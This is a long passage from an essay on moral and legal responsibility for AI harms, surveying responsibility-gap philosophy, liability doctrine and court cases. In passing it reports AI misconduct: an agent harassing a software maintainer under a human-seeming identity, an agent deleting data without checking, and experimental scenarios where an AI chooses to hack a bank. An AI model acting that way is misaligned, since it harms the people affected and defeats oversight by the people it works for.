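If the agent can't deserve blame, and everyone around it took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) named this problem. We hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible as long as it works as the manual describes. If its brakes fail without warning, we excuse him, because he lacked control. A machine that learns in use keeps changing, so no manual can describe what it will do. Matthias concludes that its maker and operator can't predict its behaviour even in principle, so they can't fairly be held responsible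 for it. He argues that society must then either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers who is to blame when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. He argues that blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander's orders influenced the weapon but didn't determine what it did. The weapon itself can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for the killing, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

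A version of the hospital case favours both of them. Suppose the hospital had tested the agent on 3,000 old referrals without one skipped letter, and had clerks check a daily sample of its work, but the agent still skipped this man's letter. Everyone took care, but the result doesn't feel like a mere accident, because the agent had the letter available and cancelled without opening it. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that can be assigned under leading theories and the amount that people strongly intuit should be assigned. By that definition, the skipped letter may leave a gap, but the unreadable scan probably doesn't, since few people would insist that somebody must be to blame for it.

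Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that consists of connecting an act with an agent's character, demanding reasons for it, and imposing consequences. People can direct most of these at the humans involved, and perhaps some at the machine, by examining its settled tendencies or correcting it. Other critics of the gap say that too many people, rather than too few, are usually responsible for AI harms.

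These replies are persuasive about explanation and repair, but less so about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish a gap in culpability from gaps in explaining oneself to those affected, in answering to the public, and in accepting a duty to prevent harm. Good records and clear roles can fill the other three gaps and still leave nobody culpable for the skipped letter.

Harm that is nobody's fault is not a new problem. Nobody was to blame when Terence Tarleton's undiagnosed tumour caused him to crash his lorry into a shop. But companies can now claim the same excuse more easily. Matthias's premise rarely supports that excuse, because a developer can foresee a kind of failure without predicting each instance. A reviewer should examine what the developer and the hospital knew and chose before accepting that there is a responsibility gap.

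Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome when every option wrongs or badly harms someone. Suppose one slot remains and two patients need it equally. A person can pretend the choice isn't tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Giving it to a colleague only moves the burden, but giving it to a machine may spare people some of that burden, provided we accept that nobody is then to blame for the result. This is a humane argument when the options really are tied, though someone still decides which choices to delegate. It doesn't help with the skipped letter, where there was a right answer, and a hospital could abuse it by describing ordinary mistakes as tragic choices.

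Christian List takes almost the opposite approach, asking whether the machine itself could fill the gap. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Philip Pettit argued that a company can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and has the control needed to choose between them. One of their examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts didn't identify individuals whose fault seemed to match the disaster. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that AI systems could in principle meet the same conditions. Neither a company nor a program needs a human brain to pursue goals and weigh reasons, and List doesn't require consciousness for responsibility.

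If we already blame companies, we can't reject blame for AI merely because it isn't human. But the comparison is weaker for current agents. A company keeps its identity for years, owns things, and has directors who can feel ashamed of it and change it. The scheduling agent lacks all of these features. List recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if someone has arranged to take over the liability. Only the second option is realistic for the hospital today.

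### Law without minds

Courts often judge conduct without deciding what anyone was thinking. They judged Menlove's handling of his haystack by the standard of ordinary prudence and ignored his sincere opinion of it. They have also dealt with actors that the law didn't recognise as persons. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that Roman slaves had no legal personality but could do business with a fund their master let them manage. The master was liable in full for deals he had ordered, and otherwise up to the value of the fund. American courts sometimes attribute a state of mind to a company by combining those of its employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge.

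Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin apply this tradition to AI in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that AI programs act on people's behalf and create risks, but don't have intentions as humans do. If liability depends on intention, a firm could escape it by replacing an employee with a program. They therefore propose objective standards. A court can presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether its conduct met a standard such as reasonable care. Courts would apply these standards to the people and companies behind the program.

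Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person. Liability under American defamation law often depends on whether the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and the chatbot may have no such state of mind. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court would look at what the chatbot's developer did to reduce the risk of false accusations. This lets the court decide the claim, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves moral blame, just as Lavinia Weston's liability as a learner driver didn't show that she was a bad person.

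### Operational agency and the Cruise collision

Some laws do require intent or knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang propose looking for evidence of these in the AI system itself. Their approach, "operational agency", treats three features of the system as stand-ins for the elements of human fault.

| Feature of the system | Stands in for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | Training that rewards fast data collection and gives legal checks a lower priority |
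| Predictive processing | Foresight | A log entry warning of probable copyright infringement, after which the agent continued |
| Safety architecture | Care | A blocklist that is easy to get around, when a better filter was available |

The court then draws a graph of the people, companies and AI agents involved, and marks each link as heavy, moderate or light according to how much it contributed to the fault. A user who asks for a market report and unknowingly sets off mass copying gets a light link, while one who tells the agent to bypass a competitor's access controls gets a heavy one. The AI never becomes a defendant. Mukherjee and Chang call it a "permeable" fiction, meaning that a court looks through the system to the people who shaped it.

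One of the paper's five case studies is the 2023 Cruise collision, in which a driverless taxi dragged a trapped pedestrian. The paper's finding of a design defect is probably right, but it depends little on the stand-ins.

They don't apply goal-directedness to the case. The manoeuvre was meant to get the car out of traffic, which is an innocent goal, and a negligence claim doesn't require a wrongful one.

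Mukherjee and Chang argue that the danger was foreseeable, since the car's sensors had detected the impact and the danger led to a federal recall. But Cruise filed the recall report on 7 November, five weeks after the collision, so it shows only what Cruise knew by then. The sensor data show what the car registered moments before it moved off, when the engineers had already written the pull-over rule. If a machine's predictions counted as its developer's foresight, the software's mistake in classifying the collision as a side impact would help Cruise. Mukherjee and Chang avoid this result by asking what a careful developer would have expected after a severe collision, which is the ordinary test of foreseeability.

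On care, they cite documents from two other companies, Waymo and Mobileye, that describe safer responses. Waymo's dates from the month of the collision and Mobileye's from the following year, so neither proves what was standard when Cruise designed its software. The recall report is better evidence because it attributes the pull-over to the wrong classification of the collision, which suggests that the car could already stay put after a frontal impact. If so, making it stay put whenever the type of collision was uncertain would have been a modest change.

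The proposal is more useful where the law requires a mental state. In its case against RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, the US government alleges that competing landlords supplied confidential data and that the software steered them all towards higher rents. Price-fixing law requires an agreement. Evidence that RealPage designed the software to coordinate prices, and made landlords justify departing from its recommendations, could help prove an agreement even if the landlords never spoke to each other.

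Mukherjee and Chang would also treat a developer as knowing any risk that its own system flagged. That is fair for a clear, repeated warning, but it would be too harsh if applied to every line of a log, because an agent that issues warnings for half its actions gives an engineer little useful information.

### What happens when jurors can't blame the AI

Ordinary people sometimes blame a machine before philosophers have settled whether it can deserve blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) asked 199 Americans, recruited through the website Prolific, to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers then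 told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. They did so most often for the leaked manuscript (40% of verdicts) and the deleted data (37%), and least often for the weight-loss plan (under 10%). The researchers had written a causal role for the company into only those first two cases, so participants weren't blaming the AI simply because there was no company to blame.

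Three participants who began with identical verdicts on the leaked manuscript show how differently people reassigned the AI's share.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave all of the AI's share to the company that deployed it. Juror B divided it among the company, the user and the victim in proportion to their existing shares. Juror C increased the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the company's. If the loss were $100,000 and the law deducted the victim's share, the victim could recover $90,000 on juror A's figures and $75,000 on juror C's.

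Nguyen and colleagues call this movement towards the victim or user "blame leakage". Measured against juror A's method, it occurred in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). Measured against juror B's, it occurred in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is the better measure of a real change of mind, because the higher one assumes that the company should take on all the AI's fault. Even the lower figure may be too high, because no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, and some people may have changed their answers anyway.

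Blaming the AI had little to do with thinking that it has a mind. The fault participants assigned to it correlated only weakly with how far they believed AI systems can plan and control themselves (0.12) or feel pain and pleasure (0.11), and both correlations could be due to chance. Finally, the researchers explained how the fault percentages would affect payment. Some participants learned of rules under which a small change in fault could wipe out the victim's compensation or make one defendant liable for everything. Few of their verdicts crossed the relevant threshold (10 of 258, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who hadn't learned of those rules).

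In their bank-hacking scenarios, Carro and Lagnado also found that blame depends on who chose the method. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average blame out of 100 was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, it was 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Also giving the AI a desire for influence made almost no difference. When the human and the AI swapped roles, participants judged the human more severely than the AI for the same action.

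Earlier experiments show no general tendency to blame machines more or less than humans that a court could correct for, and the details of the case matter more. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, a farming scenario in which a robot got less blame than a human or a company, and healthcare scenarios with little difference. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Awad and colleagues in which a human and an automated system shared the driving, and people blamed the automated system less when both made mistakes.

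### What blaming the system would achieve

Blame between people can make wrongdoers understand what they did, move them to change, and deter others. Developers can change what an AI agent does by retraining or withdrawing it, without blaming it. If a hospital clerk rebukes an agent for cancelling an appointment, the agent may behave better for the rest of that session, but the copies at other hospitals are unaffected. It is also unclear what the rebuke should address, because the session in which the agent cancelled the appointment is over and the developer may have replaced the model since.

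These obstacles may not be permanent. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley argues that engineers have good reason to build military robots that respond to moral criticism, and that punishing such robots would make sense. Punishing an agent would serve a purpose if it remembered the criticism and applied the lesson in its later work.

An agent can't compensate anyone unless it has money. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think the law could sometimes arrange compensation without deciding whether the AI is conscious. They draw on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and then harms someone. A court could seize its funds or shut down its software. For an agent with no owner, that would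 be better than leaving the victim with nobody to sue.

The hospital's agent has an owner, so the same device could do damage there. Suppose a company gives its agent an account of £50,000 and the law limits claims to that account. A precaution costing £80,000 a year would prevent £200,000 of harm. The company would take the precaution if it had to pay for all the harm, but with its losses capped at £50,000, it saves money by letting the harm happen. Mukherjee and Chang describe critics of AI personhood who fear a "legal black hole" of this kind. The European Parliament once suggested considering "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission didn't adopt the idea. English law doesn't give AI systems legal personality either.

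Blaming a machine can shield people even when no money is involved. After a volunteer software maintainer rejected an OpenClaw agent's contribution, the agent attacked him under a human-seeming identity, and its operator stayed hidden for over a week. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen and colleagues) reports that, by the volunteer's estimate, about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Because the operator was hidden, people argued about the agent's conduct and had nobody else to question. In the mock-juror experiment, one participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone, and didn't blame the company separately.

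Part of the trouble is that shares of a payment have to add up to 100%, so whatever share a juror gives the AI must come from someone else. Moral blame has no fixed total. Two people who plan a robbery together can each deserve as much blame as either would deserve alone. A reviewer can therefore write that the agent cancelled the appointment without opening a letter it could have read, and still judge the hospital's decision to let it cancel unchecked as severely as if the agent had no share in the blame.

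## Dividing fault among developer, deployer and user

When several parties are at fault for harm caused by a limit on what an AI system can do, how much each of them pays depends largely on who knew about the limit. A developer should test for limits and disclose them, a deployer should keep the system within them, and a user should not rely on the system beyond them. At each step, a reviewer can also ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, the party the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider".

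### How fault moves with knowledge

Suppose forty hospitals use the scheduling agent that misses urgency marks on faxes. The costs below are invented.

| Stage | Who knows about the limit | Cheapest useful step | Who is mainly at fault if nobody takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Nobody, but a test would reveal it | The developer tests the agent on faxes, for £4,000 | Developer |
| After the test | Developer | It writes to the hospitals, for almost nothing | Developer |
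| After the letter | Developer and hospitals | Each hospital has a clerk check its urgent faxes, for £140 a month | Hospital |
| After the hospital orders the checks | Developer, hospital and clerk | The clerk opens each fax, which takes two minutes | Clerk, if she has the time |

The developer should run the test because one test serves all forty hospitals. If each hospital ran its own for £1,000, they would spend £40,000 between them.

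The developer remains responsible after sending the letter. The clerks' checks cost the forty hospitals a total of £67,200 a year, so if the developer could make the agent stop at every fax for £20,000, its fix would again be the cheapest. But an update takes time to write and test, while a hospital can assign a clerk the next morning. A hospital that does nothing in April is therefore at fault for that month's misses, but if the developer still hasn't fixed the agent a year later, it shares the fault for the misses that continue.

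A developer that doesn't warn a hospital can't excuse itself by arguing that the hospital would have ignored the warning. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected a similar argument in *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995). Dow Corning had received reports of its breast implants rupturing but had not adequately warned surgeons. The court held that a manufacturer can leave it to doctors to warn patients only if it has told the doctors what it knows, and that Dow Corning could not escape liability by suggesting that the surgeon would not have passed a warning on. According to Mandagere, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce cites the case as an example of splitting liability between a doctor and a supplier.

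### The taskforce's account of English law

The taskforce's Legal Statement of 7 July 2026 is the main guide to how English courts might divide liability for AI harms. It isn't binding, and Mills & Reeve notes that the taskforce says it is not legal advice. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that his team had described the law as it is and deliberately offered no opinion on what it should be.

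An AI system has no legal personality, so the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) asks which of the people and companies that built, deployed or used it are liable. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that contracts will usually determine liability between companies in the supply chain. Someone who has no contract with the developer, such as a patient, would normally have to sue it in negligence. Careless users and developers of narrow applications are the most exposed to liability. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build products, is unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or that others didn't test enough.

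The division of fault broadly follows who can find the system's limits. A company that sells scheduling agents to hospitals can test them on referrals, but the developer of the underlying model can't test every use of it. A&O Shearman calls companies in the seller's position the "squeezed middle", because they may be liable to their customers but unable to recover the money from the model's developer if their contract with it excludes such claims.

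Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* summarises the taskforce as saying that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does. The taskforce's own wording covers "a developer and/or deployer", and makes an exception for acts of a kind that nobody could foresee. Greater autonomy is therefore a clearer reason to shift fault away from the user than to shift it from the hospital to the developer. If the developer supplied the agent with a setting that required approval for every cancellation and the hospital turned it off, the hospital chose the autonomy, but if the product had no such setting, the developer chose it.

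The taskforce compares an autonomous system with a child. Courts don't usually treat a child's act as breaking the chain of causation, even if the child acted deliberately, so a system's autonomous act wouldn't necessarily relieve its developer of liability. A criminal's decision to stab someone does relieve the manufacturer of the knife, but the victim can sue the criminal. Nobody can sue an AI agent, which makes the comparison with a child sensible. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that many scholars assume AI is uniquely disruptive and therefore doubt that developers and deployers should be liable.

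### Proving what caused the harm

A patient who can show that somebody was careless may still be unable to show what would have happened had they taken care. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that the drafters consulted, names opaque decision-making and highly autonomous systems among the hardest problems.

The taskforce suggests that experts can fill gaps in the evidence with experiments, such as replaying the incident under different settings. It also suggests that if records are missing because the defendant carelessly failed to keep them, a court can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. A hospital that should have logged its agent's decisions would then not benefit from failing to do so.

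Courts can also relax the ordinary test of whether the harm would have happened without the breach. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, science could not show which exposure to asbestos had caused a disease, so the court required proof only that a defendant had materially increased the risk. The taskforce thinks the opacity of AI might justify a similar approach, but A&O Shearman notes that courts have not extended this one beyond personal injury.

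Another exception covers several wrongdoers who together cause one harm. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Each carelessly discharges the same amount into a river, and together they push pollution over a threshold. If both discharges were needed to cross it, each plant would count as a cause even under the ordinary test. The exception matters more with three plants. If each discharges 40 units and harm begins above 70, no plant could have caused the harm alone, but any two could have caused it without the third. None would count as a cause under the ordinary test, but a court could hold that each materially contributed.

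Lavy regards the gap in causation as more theoretical than real. That may be true for a well-funded claimant, but a patient with a modest claim may not be able to pay an expert to replay an incident 200 times. Clyde & Co also describes a harder case, in which a clinician reasonably relies on a tool that turns out to be wrong. The clinician has not been negligent, so the patient may have to claim against the developer.

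### Whether a warning is enough

According to the taskforce, a user who ignores a system's warnings, or fails to step in when errors first appear, may receive less in damages. This is contributory negligence, which reduces damages to reflect the injured person's share of responsibility but never eliminates them. Mishcon de Reya gives the example of someone who follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards that another route would avoid.

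Courts abroad have disagreed about how far a warning protects the company that gives it. In *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court found for OpenAI. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an allegation that a radio host, Mark Walters, was involved in embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). According to the ABA Journal, Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the allegation was false, and he never published it.

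The judge gave three independent reasons for rejecting Walters's defamation claim. Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters also failed to prove the fault that defamation law requires, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it would invent facts. The judge replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman considers the claim so weak that the decision reveals little about how stronger claims would fare. He also worries that a company as large as OpenAI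 in effect sets the industry standard by which courts judge it.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's inaccurate advice. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, and the chatbot told him that he could claim the airline's bereavement fare after travelling. It also linked to the airline's policy, which contradicted this advice (Deeth Williams Wall, *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*). The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024).

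The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should trust one part of the website more than another. Lerners reports that the tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The result fits the test of knowledge and cost, because Air Canada knew its fare rules and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them, while Moffatt had no reason to suspect a mistake.

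A Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google on 28 May 2026. When someone searched for a German publishing house and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word for "scam", Google displayed an AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results. The summary said the publisher was known for dubious practices and connected it with companies accused of trapping people in subscriptions, though none of the linked pages made that connection. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publishers complained on 2 February, but a similar summary still appeared eight days later.

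The court held that the summary was Google's own statement because it contained new claims in new words and only Google could influence the algorithms (LG München I, 2026). Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that people are liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it by further research. The summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. Google could also have compared the summary with its sources. The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

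The Munich decision doesn't make Google responsible for everything in an AI Overview as if it had written it. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) describes a Berlin trademark case, decided four days later, about summaries that recommended cheaper alternatives to branded perfumes. The summaries stayed close to the linked search results, and the court treated them as a way of presenting search results rather than as Google's own advertising.

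The three decisions on false statements differ partly because the claimants had to prove different things. Walters wanted damages for defamation and had to prove fault. The publishers wanted an order to stop the statements, which a German court can grant even if the defendant was not at fault. Moffatt had to prove negligence, but he had believed the chatbot and lost money as a result.

It also matters who saw the warning. Riehl had read several warnings and didn't believe what ChatGPT told him, so the allegation did Walters no harm. People who searched for the publisher saw no warning in the summary, and a warning to users could have helped the publisher only if it changed what they believed. Similarly, a notice on a clerk's screen that the agent may make mistakes protects the hospital's patient only if it leads the clerk to open his letter.

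A general notice rarely has that effect because the clerk can't tell from it which bookings to check. If the agent handles 4,000 bookings a month, checking them all at two minutes each would take 133 hours. In its March letter, the developer singled out urgent faxes, which take less than seven hours a month to check. A company that knows of a specific limit should therefore get little credit for a general notice.

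### Lawyers and invented citations

A general warning may be enough for users who have the skill and the duty to check. In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and accepted its assurance. They kept defending the citations after the other side could not find the cases. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but he held the lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they filed and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

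Felicity Harber made a similar mistake that year when she represented herself before a British tax tribunal. Ronchetti observes that both she and the American lawyers mistook ChatGPT for an advanced search engine. The tribunal accepted that she did not know the cases were invented or how to check them. She deserves much less blame than the lawyers, who could have looked up the decisions and had a professional duty to do so.

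SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce discusses lawyers who file invented cases and makes clear that relying on AI doesn't remove professional responsibility. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) advises judges to get a basic understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do before using it.

### Benavides v Tesla

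On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

Tesla blamed McGee alone, pointing out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. In its manual, Tesla had also told drivers to use automatic steering only on limited-access highways and to stay attentive. The claimants answered that Tesla knew of this limit but let drivers turn the feature on elsewhere and did too little to keep them watching the road.

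They also showed the jury Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Tesla objected, but the judge allowed the evidence. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) says the judge was right because Tesla had used those claims to sell the feature. That seems correct, since a warning in a manual does less good if the chief executive is telling customers something more reassuring.

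In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of each claimant's compensation, which is enough to calculate the full losses.

| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
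| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | – | $242.6 million |

Punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the claimant, make up 82% of what Tesla owes, and the jury's division of fault did not reduce them. Each percentage point of fault assigned to Tesla added only $1.29 million to the total, so if the jury had found Tesla 20% responsible and made the same punitive award, Tesla would have owed about $17 million less.

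Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. Several groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. A coalition of business groups argued in another brief, summarised in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), that the law should not force carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. The owner of the tugs without radios made much the same argument in *The T. J. Hooper* and lost.

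Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If it means three times the full compensation, the limit would be $387 million, and the existing punitive damages would already be within it. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

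In some jurisdictions, an injured person can collect more from one party than its percentage share of the compensation. In the Florida case, Tesla owes only its own share, but in England a claimant can usually recover the full amount from either of two parties liable for the same damage. That party can then seek a contribution from the other. Suppose an English court holds a hospital 80% responsible and a developer 20% responsible for a patient's £300,000 loss. The patient can collect the full £300,000 from the hospital, which can then claim £60,000 from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, the hospital bears that £60,000, whereas the patient would bear it under the rule applied to Tesla.

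### The supervisor who can't intervene

McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road, but some supervisors have no realistic way to prevent a failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, the supervisor takes the blame for the failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its maker.

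One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them in an emergency.

The taskforce's view that failing to oversee AI is likely to be negligent could create more moral crumple zones if employers respond by just naming a supervisor. Suppose the hospital's agent proposes 400 cancellations a day and a clerk must approve each one. A proper check takes four minutes, so she can check 112 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. She has to approve the other 288 unread or let the work pile up. Tschider argues that a human in the loop can't overcome poor design, and the hospital designed a check that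 no clerk could complete.

Giving her more time might not be enough, because people are bad at spotting faults they rarely see. If one cancellation in 1,000 is wrong, a clerk who checks 112 a day will see a mistake about once every nine working days. The hospital can test whether she notices by planting mistakes, much as airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. The hospital has some basis for relying on her if she catches 19 of 20, but if she catches only eight, it knows the check doesn't work. A reviewer should then criticise managers who went on relying on it.

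An overburdened clerk can still be expected to tell her manager that she can't keep up. If she says nothing for months while approving cancellations unread, she shares some of the fault, though less if she had reason to fear for her job. Once she has told the manager, the hospital knows about this limit just as it knew about the faxes.

To supervise the agent properly, the clerk needs to see the referral letter, know which mistakes the agent tends to make, and have enough time to look for them. She also needs the authority to stop a cancellation without asking permission or being marked down for slow work. The hospital could arrange this without taking much of her time by sending her only the cancellations that involve urgent faxes. There are 200 of these a month, or about ten each working day, which would take her 40 minutes. If she then approved one without opening the letter, it would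 be fair to blame her.

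## Choosing between fault-based and strict liability

In one version of the case, the hospital tested the scheduling agent on 3,000 old referrals and saw no skipped letters, but the agent still skipped this patient's letter. If the developer, the hospital and the clerk all took reasonable care, none of them is at fault. The patient has still lost, say, £300,000, and the law must either leave that loss with him or make somebody else pay.

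| Rule | What the patient has to prove | Who bears the £300,000 if nobody was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | The patient |
| Product liability | The agent was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The developer if the agent was defective, otherwise the patient |
| Strict liability for an activity | The activity caused the harm | Whoever runs the activity |

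Lawyers often call product liability strict because a manufacturer can't escape it by showing that it was careful. But the claimant still has to prove a defect. An agent that cancels a patient's appointment without opening a letter it could read looks defective, so the developer would probably pay. If the agent had opened the letter and misread handwriting that most clerks would also have misread, it may have been as safe as anyone could expect. The patient would then bear the loss, as under negligence.

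Strict liability for an activity makes the defect irrelevant, though the patient must still show that nine weeks made a difference to his cancer. Legislators also have to decide who runs the activity. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the traditional example of a pet tiger, whose owner in many places must compensate anyone it hurts. A tiger usually has one owner, but an AI agent has a developer, often a separate cloud host, and a hospital that uses it.

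### Care and activity

The choice of rule also affects what firms do before anything goes wrong. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that both rules can give a firm the same reason to be careful, but only strict liability makes it pay for the harm that happens despite that care.

Suppose a deployment earns a firm £50 million a year and reasonable care costs £10 million a year. The expected annual harm to other people is £100 million if the firm takes no care and £60 million if it does. Care is worth its cost under the Hand formula, because spending £10 million prevents £40 million of expected harm.

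| Firm's choice | Firm's result under negligence | Firm's result under strict liability | Result for everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy without care | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Deploy with care | +40 | −20 | −20 |
| Don't deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under negligence, a careful firm owes its victims nothing, so it deploys and gains 40. The victims lose 60, and society is 20 worse off. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay the victims 60, so it doesn't deploy.

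Strict liability doesn't stop deployments that earn enough to cover their harm. Suppose the firm could sell to five groups of hospitals, earning 120, 100, 80, 50 and 30, with the same costs and harm for each group. Under negligence it sells to all five, for a net gain to society of 30. Under strict liability it sells only to the first three, for a net gain of 90.

A negligence court could in theory reach the same result by treating "don't deploy" as a precaution that costs 40 in lost profit and prevents harm of 60. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view would allow this, since it holds that a court may ask whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. But the judge would need to know what the deployment was worth to everyone, and it is far easier to prove that somebody should have read a fax than that the hospital should not have used an agent.

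The result changes if people who pay the firm nothing also benefit. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence partly because it takes better account of such benefits. If the deployment that earns 50 also gives outsiders benefits worth 35, society gains 15 from it, but under strict liability the firm still expects to lose 20 and doesn't deploy. In this example, negligence gives the better result whenever the outside benefits are worth more than 20. A scheduling agent probably creates few outside benefits, since hospitals pay for most of what it does, but a model that helps scientists find new drugs may create many.

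Potential victims may also change their behaviour. Under fault-based liability, a company can't recover its losses from a careful developer, so it has a strong reason to secure its own servers. Under strict liability it has less reason, unless courts reduce its damages when it has been careless. The cancer patient can do little to protect himself under either rule.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

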